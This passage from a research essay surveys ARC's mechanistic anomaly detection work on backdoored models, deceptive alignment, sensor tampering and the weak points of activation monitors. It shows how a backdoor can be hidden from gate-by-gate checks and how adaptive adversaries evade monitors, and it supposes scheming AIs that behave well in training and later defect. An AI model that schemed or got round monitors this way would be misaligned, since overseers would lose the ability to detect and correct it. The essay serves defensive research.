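which is less than one in a million. An alarm at depth 30 therefore almost never goes off on a normal input.

A rare backdoor, in contrast, forces a great depth somewhere. Suppose that on the trigger the original tree checks a bits and the altered tree checks b bits. Any other input that matches the trigger on all of those bits follows the same two paths, so the trees disagree on it as well. At least a share 2^−(a+b) of all inputs match in this way. If the backdoor may change at most a share ε = 2⁻⁶⁰ of the answers, then

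2^−(a+b) ≤ 2⁻⁶⁰, so a + b ≥ 60

At least one of the two paths must then have a depth of 30 or more. The trigger was drawn at random after the attacker had fixed the original tree, so the path in the original tree is that deep in fewer than one in a million games. In all other games, the deep path is in the altered tree, and the alarm goes off.

If the attacker could choose the trigger instead of having it drawn at random, they would start with an original tree that has a very deep leaf, use an input that reaches this leaf as the trigger, and make the altered tree shallow there. The altered tree's depth would then look normal.

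The defense takes no more computation than evaluating the tree once, and it needs no random samples. Learning these trees is much slower, and researchers don't know whether any efficient algorithm can do it from random examples alone. The proof requires the inputs to be equally likely, or at least their bits to be independent. Christiano and colleagues suspect that similar checks would work for other functions that divide their inputs into regions and give one answer in each.

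They call such a defense "mechanistic" because it uses how the function computes its answer on this input and ignores its behavior on other inputs. The depth of the leaf is an anomaly score, like those that statistical detectors compute from activations, but here a theorem guarantees that a rare backdoor raises it. No comparable theorem connects the size of a backdoor in a neural network to the Mahalanobis distance of its activations.

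### Where deceptive alignment breaks the rules

When Christiano and colleagues apply the game to deceptive alignment, f is a model that cooperates on every input, f\* is a deceptively aligned model, D is the training distribution, and the trigger is an input on which the deceptive model stops cooperating.

The theorem on unlimited computing is somewhat encouraging, because the defender can win when ε is small compared with 1/d. A deceptive model that survives training should have a small ε. If ε were large compared with 1/d, the model would have misbehaved often enough in training for the training process to correct it. This argument, from the Alignment Research Center, assumes that the amount of training data grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

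But the defender wins because the trigger is random. In deceptive alignment the trigger isn't random, because the model defects on whichever inputs its own reasoning identifies as safe to defect on. This reasoning depends on the training data and the model's architecture, and no step in the game represents it.

The failure is clearest for relearning. Suppose a developer trains several new models on a deceptive model's answers to ordinary training inputs. The answers are all good, so the new training data contains no defection. In the game, this makes the new models likely to answer as f would. Here it guarantees very little, because the original training data may also have contained no defection and still produced a deceptive model. Training the new models in a similar way could make them deceptive too, and their vote would then confirm the bad output.

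Other ways of making a model behave more "normally" may have the same problem. The Alignment Research Center worries that many of them favor deception, because planning toward a goal is a deeper and more general strategy than the alternatives. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes how ordinary training could reinforce a goal such as being widely deployed. An AI with that goal has a reason to look aligned in every evaluation, so training would reward a drift toward it, and more training might make the model smarter without correcting the goal.

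Christiano and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful about sampling nearby functions. The sample depends little on the fine details of the given function, so it might reveal a flaw that was there from the start as well as one that an attacker added later, though they have not proved this.

The negative result on circuits applies only loosely to trained networks. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce cryptographic obfuscation. The Alignment Research Center considers it much more plausible that a trained network is obfuscated in an informal sense, since researchers still cannot explain most of what these networks do.

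### What access to training could add

A developer who fears deceptive alignment has the training data and a record of every training step, which the defender in the game lacks. In the proof about circuits, the attacker relies on a secret key, and a defender with the key could easily recognize the trigger. The Alignment Research Center concludes that information about training might make detection computationally feasible even in the worst case.

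So far this is an argument by analogy. A key is a short string that lets its holder solve the detection problem immediately, and nobody has shown that a training record contains anything comparable. The record of a large training run might be as hard to interpret as the finished network. ARC's plan to record structure as it forms depends on similar access and is still far from a method.

The Alignment Research Center proposed several variants of the game to make the question precise. In one, the defender sees every step of the attacker's computation, which represents watching a training run. In another, a learning algorithm must produce the original function from a dataset. In a third, the attacker chooses the trigger but has limited computing power. No theorem appears to have settled the first variant by December 2026, but several results cover defenders who get more information in other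 ways.

The closest work is *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026). It covers attackers who can plant a backdoor only through the labels of training examples, which is how most published backdoors in language models work. The defender knows the training procedure and has as many labeled examples of triggers and ordinary inputs as the attacker used. The backdoor has to work on new triggers and stay inactive on other inputs, so the attacker's training must have taught the model a rule that separates the two. The defender can learn that rule by running the same procedure on the labeled examples. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn this way, the attacker's training can't install it either. Obfuscation is no longer an obstacle because the attacker can't write the backdoor function directly.

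Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers and two kinds of secret rule. The easy rule depended on the number in one secret position, and the hard rule combined all the numbers with secret weights. With 10,000 trigger examples, the backdoored models applied the easy rule to new inputs with 0.86 to 0.94 accuracy, and the defender's reconstruction reached 0.85 to 0.93. On the hard rule, both the models and the reconstruction stayed at about 0.5, no better than guessing, although the models had memorized most of their training examples.

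The theorem requires the defender to have representative examples of the trigger, but a run-time detector has to catch the first trigger before anyone has such examples. Kaneko tried to generate them with an existing tool that searches a backdoored model for likely triggers. For triggers made of one or two strings, these examples worked as well as real ones. For three to eight strings, the defender needed roughly three times as many, and for ten strings, most runs fell short of 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples. Deceptive alignment fits the theorem even less well, because no one supplies labels that mark where the model should defect.

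A defender with access to the training set can also look for the poisoned examples. The thesis *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) proves that, under suitable assumptions, learning a classifier that resists a backdoor is equivalent to finding and deleting the corrupted examples. This does not help a defender if the model becomes deceptive without any corrupted examples in its training data.

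Having the training data may not be enough for detection, even against a human attacker. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser and others, 2022), which studies models at rest, includes a backdoor that no efficient inspector can find even with both the weights and the training data, because the attacker tampers only with the randomness used in training. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends such results to a class of deep networks and to inspectors with unlimited computing power. Knowledge of how a model was made would therefore have to include where its random numbers came from.

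Repeating parts of the training can catch dishonest trainers without any theory of what a backdoor looks like. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) considers a client who pays cloud companies to train a model. The client divides the training into short runs and sends some of them to several companies at once. Honest companies return similar models, while a company that is also teaching the model a backdoor returns one that differs more. When half of the companies each inserted their own backdoor, the method identified 99.6% of them. It also remained effective against several attackers who knew how it worked.

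The method requires that some companies be honest and that the dishonest ones not collude. Those conditions are reasonable when buying computing, but they don't help if honest training itself produces a deceptive model. Every company could then return a model with the same deception, and the comparison would find nothing unusual.

A defender can also use knowledge of the task instead of knowledge of the training. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and uses the program to compute x + u, then y − u, and then the sum of the two results. Each of the three calls is wrong 15% of the time, so the final answer is wrong at most 45% of the time. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the majority answer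 makes errors very rare, without the user having to find out which inputs were bad.

Goldwasser and colleagues apply the same idea to backdoored models whose correct outputs are close to a linear or polynomial function of the input. Unlike in the game of Christiano and colleagues, the attacker may choose the trigger. But the attacker does not choose the data, and the defender knows what kind of function the correct outputs follow. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that no such method works for every distribution of data. For the tasks given to language models, nobody knows a formula that the correct outputs follow.

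Besides relying on training access, Christiano and colleagues favor mechanistic defenses, because these might transfer to deceptive alignment where relearning would not. A deceptive model needs some mechanism for determining whether it is still in training. If that mechanism behaves on a trigger in a way it almost never does on training inputs, a detector could look for the difference without knowing how the mechanism arose. Decision trees are one of very few examples to build on, and the obvious extension to Boolean formulas fails, because a formula can contain a backdoor even when every gate receives a common pattern of inputs.

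## Can an unusual mechanism be built from ordinary-looking parts?

A detector that checks the parts of a computation one at a time can miss an anomaly that lies only in how the parts combine. Christiano's 2022 post for the Alignment Research Center includes an example from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules. Two sensors each watch one cell. In the trusted data, whenever the second sensor fires exactly 200 steps after the first, a single glider (a small pattern that travels diagonally) has passed both. On a new input, two separate gliders hit the sensors 200 steps apart by coincidence. Both gliders and the delay are ordinary, but the delay has a different cause than it did in the trusted data.

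ARC, unlike supporters of statistical detectors, expects that an adversary could keep every simple statistic of the activations normal, in which case only an explanation of the whole computation would reveal the anomaly.

### The order of moves

In most benchmarks, researchers choose their detectors after the anomalies have been created, so they can try several on the same anomalies and see which works best. Christiano's post suggests a harder test, in which the defender must commit to a detector before the attacker decides how to put the backdoor into the model. If he were confident that the defender would reliably win, he would consider that meaningful evidence that we can tell different mechanisms apart inside a model.

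Suppose there are two kinds of backdoor and two detectors, and each detector catches only a different one of the two kinds. A defender who sees the backdoor before choosing a detector always wins, but one who has to choose first always loses, because the attacker picks the other kind. A benchmark can show that some detector catches each of its anomalies, but the harder test is whether a single detector catches whatever the attacker makes. The formal game of Christiano and colleagues uses the harder order, in which the defender chooses first.

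Published tests of mechanistic anomaly detectors mostly use easier cases. Johnston and colleagues describe their datasets as relatively simple tasks with simple triggers. They also found that anomalies were generally easier to detect when the model's behavior changed more, and an adversary has no reason to choose a large change. EleutherAI acknowledges in its *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* that it did not test whether its detectors withstand an adversary. Christiano points out that researchers can plant backdoors even in very small models and easily tell whether a detector has caught them, so harder tests would not be difficult to set up.

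### A backdoor that no single gate reveals

Thomas Read found a small example of what an attacker can do by moving second. It appears in the paper by Christiano and colleagues and is about Boolean formulas, which combine bits with AND and OR gates. The obvious detector for a formula resembles the depth check for decision trees. The defender works out how often random inputs give each gate each pattern of 0s and 1s, and raises an alarm if a new input gives some gate a very rare pattern.

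With four input bits, the original formula is simply x₄ AND x₃. The altered formula is

((x₁ ∨ x₄x₂)x₂ ∨ x₄x₃)x₃

where ∨ means OR and two terms written side by side mean AND. The two formulas give the same answer on 15 of the 16 possible inputs. They differ only on 1110, where the original outputs 0 and the altered formula outputs 1. The table follows that input through the six gates of the altered formula and gives the probability that a random input would produce the same pattern at that gate.

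| Gate | What it computes | Pattern on 1110 | Probability of that pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₄ AND x₂ | 0, 1 | 1/4 |
| 2 | x₁ OR gate 1 | 1, 0 | 3/8 |
| 3 | gate 2 AND x₂ | 1, 1 | 3/8 |
| 4 | x₄ AND x₃ | 0, 1 | 1/4 |
| 5 | gate 3 OR gate 4 | 1, 0 | 1/4 |
| 6 | gate 5 AND x₃ | 1, 1 | 5/16 |

At gate 2, for example, x₁ is 1 with probability 1/2 and gate 1 outputs 0 with probability 3/4. The two are independent, so the pattern has probability 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8. Every gate receives a common input pattern, although the whole input has a probability of only 1/16.

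The gap grows quickly with more bits. The general formula repeats the same three gates for each k from 2 to n − 1. It takes a running value that starts as x₁, combines it with xₙxₖ through OR, and then combines the result with xₖ through AND. The trigger is a string of 1s followed by a single 0. On the trigger, the three gates at step k receive patterns with probabilities

1/4,  1/8 + 2⁻ᵏ  and  1/4 + 2^−(k+1)

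Every pattern a gate receives has a probability of at least 1/8, however long the formula is, while the probability of the trigger is 2⁻ⁿ. With n = 30 bits, the backdoor affects about one input in a billion.

The mechanism looks ordinary because ordinary inputs produce the same patterns for a different reason. When the last bit is 1, the term xₙxₖ keeps setting the running value back to 1, so later gates often receive a 1. On the trigger, the last bit is 0, and the 1 has been passed along from x₁. A gate receives the same 1 in both cases, much as a sensor in the Game of Life gives the same reading whichever glider hits it.

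### What a better description reveals

Multiplying out the altered formula exposes the backdoor. With four bits, the part (x₁ ∨ x₄x₂)x₂ becomes x₁x₂ ∨ x₄x₂. Putting this back and multiplying by x₃ gives

x₁x₂x₃ ∨ x₄x₂x₃ ∨ x₄x₃

The middle term is redundant, because x₄x₃ is 1 whenever x₄x₂x₃ is. Removing it leaves x₁x₂x₃ ∨ x₄x₃, which is the original formula plus one extra term. With n bits, the extra term is x₁x₂…xₙ₋₁, which equals 1 with probability 2^−(n−1), or about one in 537 million for 30 bits. The gate-by-gate check that failed on the altered formula would succeed on the rewritten one, because the final OR gate receives a 1 from the extra term and a 0 from the original term only on the trigger.

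ARC's algorithm for anomaly detection would also work on the rewritten formula. With 30 bits, the formula outputs 1 on about a quarter of random inputs, and the term x₃₀x₂₉ accounts for all but roughly four in a billion of those cases. For any ε above that share, the defender can drop the extra term from the explanation. The shortened explanation then predicts 0 on the trigger, while the formula outputs 1, so the input gets a score of 0 and raises an alarm.

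Some statistical detectors can still succeed here. In the four-bit version, gate 4 still computes the original formula, so its output matches the final output on every input except 1110. A Mahalanobis detector that tracks correlations would give that input a high anomaly score, because the two outputs never differ on trusted data. A detector that keeps only the variances takes less compute but would miss the mismatch, because a 0 at gate 4 and a 1 at the output are each common. Read's formula therefore shows that checking each part separately can fail, but not that every statistical detector would.

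An anomaly can also leave every pair looking normal, so tracking pairs is not a general solution. In the earlier example of three activations whose product is always +1 on trusted data, the change is visible only when all three are checked together. A layer with 4,096 activations has about 8 million pairs, 11 billion triples and 12 trillion groups of four. Checking more groups also produces more false alarms, since every ordinary input contains some rare combination. If the detector for the four-bit formula checks the whole input at once, all 16 inputs look equally rare. The defender needs a way to identify the combinations that matter, such as a good explanation.

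A researcher at the Alignment Research Center makes a similar point about neural networks. No single neuron can be deceptively aligned, but checking neurons one at a time would still miss deception, because it depends on how they interact. The researcher wants to divide the network into pieces that are simple and also independent enough that they can't combine to produce a bad outcome. The gates in Read's formula are simple but not independent, because the last bit feeds into every step.

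Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defense for Boolean formulas might begin by rewriting the formula. Multiplying everything out is generally impractical, because a product of 30 brackets such as (x₁ ∨ x₂)(x₃ ∨ x₄)… expands into more than a billion terms. The defender would have to find a useful rewriting without trying every possible one. The impossibility result for general circuits leaves open whether formulas have an efficient defense. Read designed the example to defeat one kind of check, so we can't infer from it how often ordinary training produces such structures.

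### Does an explanation always exist?

The backdoor in Read's formula has a one-line description. ARC believes that surprising behavior in a neural network always has an explanation too. In 2025, ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turned part of this belief into a mathematical conjecture. The conjecture builds on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's proposal that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason. If 11% of the digits of π turned out to be 3s, instead of the expected 10%, mathematicians would expect someone to find out why, even if nobody could prove it.

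The conjecture is about reversible circuits, in which no gate turns two different inputs into the same output. A reversible circuit C that takes 3n bits and returns 3n bits has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

This would be an extraordinary coincidence in a circuit that behaved like a random shuffle. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that does too. We would expect about 1,024 such cases. The chance of none is about

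(1 − 2⁻¹⁰)^(2²⁰) ≈ 10⁻⁴⁴⁵

Some circuits do have the property, but there is a reason they do. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns ten final zeros into ten final ones.

The conjecture holds that there is a fast (polynomial-time) program V, called a verifier, that reads a circuit C and a text π and meets two conditions:

- For every circuit with property P, there is a text π of reasonable (polynomial) length that makes V accept.
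- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no text makes V accept.

The text serves as an explanation. ARC first considered a simpler property, that a circuit outputs 1 on every input. One problem was that a verifier could test a few random inputs and ignore the text, so the conjecture would have been true for a reason unrelated to explanations.

The second condition makes ARC's conjecture weaker than a claim about proofs. V may accept some circuits that lack the property, as long as it rejects 99% of random circuits. If V had to reject every circuit without the property, it would be checking proofs, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Every true claim of the form "no input does this" would then have a short proof that a computer can check quickly.

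V cannot avoid some mistakes. By the same kind of estimate, a circuit that leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the rest without any pattern has about a 37% chance of having property P. V has to accept every such circuit that has P. There may be nothing to point out about these circuits except the untouched bits, so V would also accept similar circuits that lack P. An accepted explanation therefore makes it plausible that a circuit has P but doesn't guarantee it.

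If the conjecture is true, V would check heuristic arguments, at least those about this property. That would be a step toward the general language for explanations that ARC has been looking for since 2022. It would also support ARC's view that when a trained network performs well, which is extremely unlikely with random weights, there must be a reason that can be written down. It would not prove this view, because the conjecture covers only one property of one kind of circuit.

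If the conjecture is false, some circuits have a wildly improbable property that no reasonably short text can explain to any fast verifier. A model could then behave well on every trusted input without any usable explanation for a detector to compare new inputs with, which would be a serious problem for anomaly detection. ARC says a false conjecture might make it lose faith in explaining neural networks and change direction. It adds that the conjecture may be badly worded, and so could turn out true or false for uninteresting reasons that have nothing to do with explanations. It thinks an uninteresting proof is more likely than an uninteresting disproof.

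ARC expects that if the conjecture is true, it probably can't be proved or disproved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, with one plausible extra assumption, a slightly weakened version of the conjecture implies much stronger versions.

### Finding the explanation and using it

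Even if the conjecture is true, the defender would still need to find an explanation. *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), names finding explanations as the likely main technical risk, because it is the one step without a simple intuitive reason to expect success. In 2025 ARC proposed a version of its matching sampling principle in which a second algorithm builds the explanation while the network trains. The second algorithm uses the same random numbers as the training run and takes about as long. If it works, it would roughly double the cost of training, which ARC considers well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

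In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano bases his optimism on the history of mathematics. Mathematicians have discovered thousands of surprising patterns by hand and have reliably explained them by hand. Gradient descent, the standard training method, now discovers much more complicated patterns, and Christiano hopes it could also find the explanations if researchers knew how to set up the search.

Dávid Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, is more doubtful. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), Matolcsi calls the no-coincidence principle dubious but somewhat plausible, and worries more about what an explanation is allowed to take for granted. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and nothing inside the network explains this further, so an explanation has to take it for granted. But if the explanation may also take for granted that the model behaves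 well when asked, it can't reveal deception. A search for the best explanation could also take too little for granted. If a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth but doesn't know about gravity, the search could waste its compute rediscovering Newton's theory.

An ARC researcher replied in 2026 that the plan had changed. ARC now aims to explain everything a network computes and to assume only facts about its input data, preferring the simplest facts that work. Such a method can assume that "Obama" follows "Barack", which takes up a tiny part of the model, but it should not assume that the model always behaves well, because that claim is about as complicated as the model itself. This rule is clearer than the one Matolcsi criticized, but the researcher acknowledges that separating facts about the data from the network's own computation still needs real work.

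Even a defender with a good explanation may be unable to tell which mechanism produced an output. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* gives an example from number theory. The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime by choosing a random number a below n and testing whether aⁿ leaves the remainder a when divided by n. Every prime passes for any choice of a, but so do a few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers.

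The smallest Carmichael number is 561, which equals 3 × 11 × 17. It passes the Fermat test because it has no repeated prime factor and because subtracting 1 from each factor gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. A prime n passes because its only prime factor is n itself, and n − 1 always divides n − 1. The test gives the same result for these two different reasons, and its output doesn't show which one applies.

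A better test can distinguish primes from composite numbers such as 561 that pass the Fermat test. When the divisor is prime, a number's square leaves a remainder of 1 only if the number itself leaves a remainder of 1 or −1. But 2¹⁴⁰ leaves a remainder of 67 when divided by 561, and 67² leaves a remainder of 1, so 561 can't be prime. People used the Fermat test for a long time before anyone found such improvements, and there is no obvious way to derive them automatically from the original test. A neural network might similarly learn a computation that works for two different reasons without containing anything that distinguishes between them.

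ARC knew of no pair of clearly distinct mechanisms that an efficient test couldn't tell apart. Still, it thought there was only about a 20% chance that this holds as a general theorem, in a form strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. If no efficient algorithm can tell two mechanisms apart, other interpretability methods would fail to do so too. The defender would then need another approach, such as making the sensors so hard to fool that doing the task properly is easier.

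### What hiding costs a trained network

Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026) found in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* that an adaptive adversary can defeat current monitors of a language model's activations, including statistical detectors of unusual activations. This confirms that harmful behavior in trained networks does not have to look unusual to a given monitor, though it does not show that every possible monitor would miss it.

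Some probe architectures held up better than others, which helps defenders because their choice of monitor makes a difference even if none is safe. To learn which architectures are stronger, a defender has to test each one against an adversary who adapts to it.

Hiding can also make a model perform worse, an effect that Bailey and colleagues call an "obfuscation tax". When a model had to write database queries in SQL, a complex task, evading the monitors made its queries worse. A plausible reason is that doing the task well depends on many of the activations that a monitor checks, so keeping them within the range it accepts limits how the model can use them for the task.

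Read's formula shows that hiding a backdoor does not always affect performance. With 30 bits, the disguised version uses 84 gates and the plain version with the same backdoor uses 30, but they give identical answers. Nobody knows whether hiding would affect the performance of a much more capable model, and such a model might be able to lose some performance and still succeed.

The drop in performance also protects against some harms better than others. An AI trying to slip a subtle flaw into a large program needs most of its ability, so the drop could make it fail or leave mistakes that a reviewer notices. Deleting a file or sending a password to an outsider takes very little skill, so even a badly impaired model could do either. Bailey and colleagues conclude that their suggestions reduce the weakness of these monitors but don't completely fix it.

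## Does "unusual" pick out what is harmful?

Even a detector that no adversary could fool would only separate new mechanisms from familiar ones, while a defender wants to separate harmful outputs from harmless ones. The detector could flag a good plan because it works in a way that never occurred in the trusted set, and it could miss a harmful act that comes from the same mechanism as a long record of good behavior.

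### A new way to protect the diamond

Christiano's 2022 post for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) lists three ways a diamond can appear safe: nobody tries to steal it, a clever defense stops a thief, or a thief takes it and tampers with the sensors. Christiano thought ARC's algorithm could probably distinguish tampering from a clever defense. But if the trusted set contains no attempted thefts, the algorithm may also distinguish a clever defense from the case where nobody tries to steal the diamond. It would then flag both the defense and the tampering, so an AI that had to avoid being flagged could not stop a thief.

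In a comment on the Alignment Research Center post, Vaniver argued that this is the typical case. People would want a powerful AI to cure a cancer that nobody can cure now, and there is no trusted example of a patient recovering from it for the normal reason. Christiano replied that the patient should appear healthy on camera for the normal reason, but does not have to be healthy for the normal reason. Xu likewise told Filan that the diamond should appear on camera for the normal reason, but may be in the vault for any reason.

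The defender can avoid some false alarms by choosing which parts of the system the detector examines. Xu describes a system in which a policy proposes an action, a predictor predicts what the cameras will show, and a third network checks that footage for a diamond. If the detector ignores the policy, an unusual way of thinking up a plan raises no alarm. Filan tested this with a story in which the devil appears and the AI can save the diamond only by beating him at chess. The detector may still raise an alarm, because the predictor has to work out how a chess game keeps the diamond in place. Xu agreed that this is probably a different mechanism from building a wall.

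Sometimes a defender can accept the extra alarms. Xu describes a routine in which people inspect every flagged case and add the harmless mechanisms to an approved list. Christiano thinks flagging unfamiliar situations for human oversight may be an acceptable and sufficient response to deceptive alignment. The routine works only if the world changes slowly and people can judge what they inspect. In Xu's hard case, a meteor is heading for Earth and the AI has to do something drastic and unprecedented. A scheming AI might choose the same moment to rebel because everyone is distracted.

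Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher, doubts that the right boundary can ever be defined by a set of examples. Suppose the trusted set contains no nanobots. A robber sends a swarm of them to grab the diamond, the AI builds its own swarm and shoots them down, and the diamond drops back into place before it leaves the vault. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that, under any definition, the diamond would count as having stayed for the usual reason while tampering would still count as anomalous.

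The rest of ARC agreed with Matolcsi that something as strange as the nanobots would probably cause a false alarm, but they disagreed about milder cases. Matolcsi expected a false alarm whenever a robber brought a somewhat different type of drill, while colleagues expected one only for more outlandish events. Matolcsi adds that this disagreement may not be meaningful, because nobody has an algorithm whose behavior they could disagree about. Another ARC researcher, replying under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, listed false positives among the objections that worried them most.

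### Two sensors and a shared cause

Christiano thinks the problem has no solution when there is only one sensor. The camera image is the result of a long chain of causes, and nothing singles out "the diamond is safe" from the other links. A second sensor helps. If the diamond also sits on a pressure plate, the fact that it is safe explains both the image and the weight, so the defender can look for the nearest cause that the two readings share.

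Xu illustrates this with a diamond that is present half the time, so each of two sensors reports a diamond half the time. If the sensors were independent, both would report one in 25% of cases. Both actually do so in about 50% of cases, and the explanation for the difference is that the same diamond causes both readings.

The proposed test modifies the ε algorithm. It searches for a sub-explanation that meets two requirements:

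- On the trusted set, it accounts for nearly all of the cases in which both sensors report a diamond.
- On the new input, it accounts for the camera reading and the plate reading taken separately.

Of the qualifying sub-explanations, the test picks the one that explains the least of the sensors' agreement on the new input. If that sub-explanation leaves the agreement unexplained, the test raises an alarm.

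Suppose the AI builds a wall, which never happened in the trusted set. The sub-explanation has to include the link from the wall to the diamond's safety, because without it neither sensor reading has an explanation. It also has to include the link from a safe diamond to agreement between the sensors, because the trusted data depend on that link. Together these links explain why the sensors agree, so the detector doesn't flag the wall as an anomaly.

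Now suppose someone fakes both readings. The sub-explanation has to include the tampering as a cause of each reading, but it can leave out the fact that tampering makes the two readings agree. If each sensor gives a false reading once in 1,000 cases, independently of the other, both do so about once in a million. The sub-explanation therefore explains the trusted set almost as well without that fact, but it no longer explains the agreement on the new input at all.

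With methods such as cumulant propagation, an explanation can cover each of two readings but not the fact that both occurred, because the argument can include the averages and omit the covariance. Xu concedes that this sounds absurd.

Xu also gives an example with five levers, each of which costs $1 to pull. Levers 1, 2 and 3 together build a wall that stops the robber. Lever 4 switches on one sensor and lever 5 the other. A search for the cheapest plan that turns on both sensors would find the $2 plan of pulling levers 4 and 5. With the two-sensor test, that plan raises an alarm, and the cheapest plan that passes is the $3 wall.

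Filan objected that tampering can have a shared cause too, because the AI wants the diamond to appear safe. If the AI is good at getting what it wants, this predicts both readings. The test can leave out a shared cause's effect on the agreement between readings if that cause played almost no part in the trusted data, but an AI that always wants the diamond to appear safe wanted that on the trusted set as well. Xu answered that an explanation has to follow the steps by which an action works, such as altering one sensor and then the other, and can't stop at what the AI wanted. He was not sure this answer was right.

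Improving the sensors causes a different problem. If an AI keeps the people who watch the cameras healthy and alert, their judgments may become more accurate and agree more often, which also changes how the readings relate to one another. Xu suggests changing sensors gradually. If someone adds a sixth camera to the existing five, the detector ignores it until the defender has collected a new trusted set, using the first five to check that all is well. Replacing every camera at once would leave the defender with no way to make this check.

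Christiano proposed a small test world for these ideas. A robot on a grid has 200 steps before a robber wakes up. It can push rocks to trap the robber, or put diamond-colored objects in front of the cameras and an object of the right weight on the plate. By the time he published the proposal, though, ARC had mostly set the two-sensor method aside until it better understood what an explanation is.

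### Tampering that is only half done

ARC's later proposal, which Matolcsi described after leaving ARC, also relies on agreement between sensors, but it considers what they would show if the AI carried out only some of its proposed actions. It assumes a predictor can work this out. An honest plan to protect the diamond may fail if it is only partly carried out, and every camera would then show an empty vault. But if the AI only partly completes a plan to tamper with the cameras, one may show a diamond while another shows none. The defender rejects the plan if any subset of its actions would lead to such a contradiction.

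This would handle the nanobots well. If half of its swarm were missing, the AI might lose the diamond, but the cameras would still agree. The table shows this success and two cases that Matolcsi raises as objections.

| The AI's full plan | With part of the plan missing | Do the cameras agree? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight off the robber's nanobots | The robber may take the diamond | Yes | Correctly accepted |
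| Fake the footage from both cameras | One camera shows the real, empty vault | No | Correctly rejected |
| Hire people to fake both cameras | The people do the whole job or never start | Yes | Wrongly accepted |
| Guard the diamond and both cameras from a robber who also tampers | The robber takes the diamond and fakes the unguarded camera | No | Wrongly rejected |

ARC's idea for the hired-helpers case was to delete parts of the explanation instead of parts of the plan. The explanation would include separate statements that the helpers will fake the first camera and that they will fake the second, so deleting either statement would make the cameras disagree. Matolcsi never understood how this would work in general. An explanation of honest protection also includes facts such as gravity being constant, and it is unclear whether the cameras would still agree if that fact were deleted.

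ARC has also argued for treating delegation as a separate problem. In ARC's discussion of indistinguishable mechanisms, Christiano notes that people can supervise an AI's actions closely for signs that it is creating or recruiting another agent. He adds that such an agent would still have to tamper deliberately, so a method that detects deliberate tampering might extend to it. A more modest 2026 reply under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* accepts that an AI built by an aligned AI is not guaranteed to be aligned. ARC would offer the first AI its alignment techniques, as it does human researchers, but doesn't promise that all later systems will be safe.

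The outside enemy is harder to dismiss, because protecting the sensors is part of what the defender wants the AI to do. According to Matolcsi, ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution.

Testing every subset would also take too long, because a plan with only 20 actions has more than a million subsets. Matolcsi expects an efficient search could get around this and worries more that no one has a concrete algorithm for any of it. If the AI's plan were in English, the defender could delete sentences without any theory of explanations. If people couldn't read the plan, the defender could still delete pieces at random, or add noise to the model's activations and watch for signs of deception. Matolcsi considers such experiments very promising but doesn't see why they need ARC's theory. To Matolcsi, the idea seemed like a later addition, made once ARC saw that its original proposal would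 flag harmless novelty. Matolcsi acknowledges possibly misunderstanding ARC's version, particularly the part about deleting explanations.

### A slow model that defines the right answer

ARC often worked on an easier problem called safe distillation, which removes the dispute about what counts as an anomaly. The defender has a trusted model T that answers well but very slowly, after long written reasoning, and developers train a faster and smarter model U to do the same tasks. U might be a schemer that answers well only in training. An anomaly is an input on which U does something different from T. The detector has to find these inputs in about the time U takes to run, so it can't run T each time.

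Running T on a random 1% of inputs would reveal frequent disagreements, but if a model acted against its users only once, this check would miss it 99% of the time. The detector therefore has to predict T's answer from what happens inside U. This is possible in principle because U learned to solve the same problems.

Matolcsi doubts that having T helps with this. ARC's rough plan was to match the parts of U with the parts of T that do the same work, then use those parts of U to predict T's answer. In Matolcsi's example, T plays chess by minimax and U is a strong chess program. Minimax examines every possible continuation, which takes exponential time. T and U often choose the same move, but nothing in U is likely to correspond to the steps of an exhaustive search. Matching a quick answer to a long chain of reasoning looks similarly hopeless. If the models can also search the web, they agree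 partly because of what is on the web, so no purely mathematical explanation will fully account for their agreement.

If Matolcsi is right, T makes the question precise without making it easier to answer. This would be a setback for ARC because, as Matolcsi recalls, most of its theoretical work at the time assumed something like T.

ARC's plans as of 2026 partly address this problem, because they no longer seem to need this kind of matching. In the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, a reader asked what it would mean to explain a chess program. ARC answered that a good explanation would estimate how often the program wins from a given position, using less computation than playing the games. If the program deliberately played badly in some position, the estimate would fall, because the explanation has to include how trying affects winning. The defender would see the lower estimate but would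 not be told that the program had stopped trying. ARC expects such an explanation to be about as hard to find for a chess program as for a language model.

### A betrayal for the usual reason

Harmful acts that use a familiar mechanism are the opposite problem. Matolcsi describes a schemer that always does whatever will help it gain power in the long run, which means behaving well during training and attacking its users later. Broadly, it does both for the same reason, so a detector with a broad notion of "the usual reason" would miss the attack. A narrow notion might catch it, but would also flag many harmless novelties. Matolcsi never understood why ARC expects to find a definition in between that avoids both errors.

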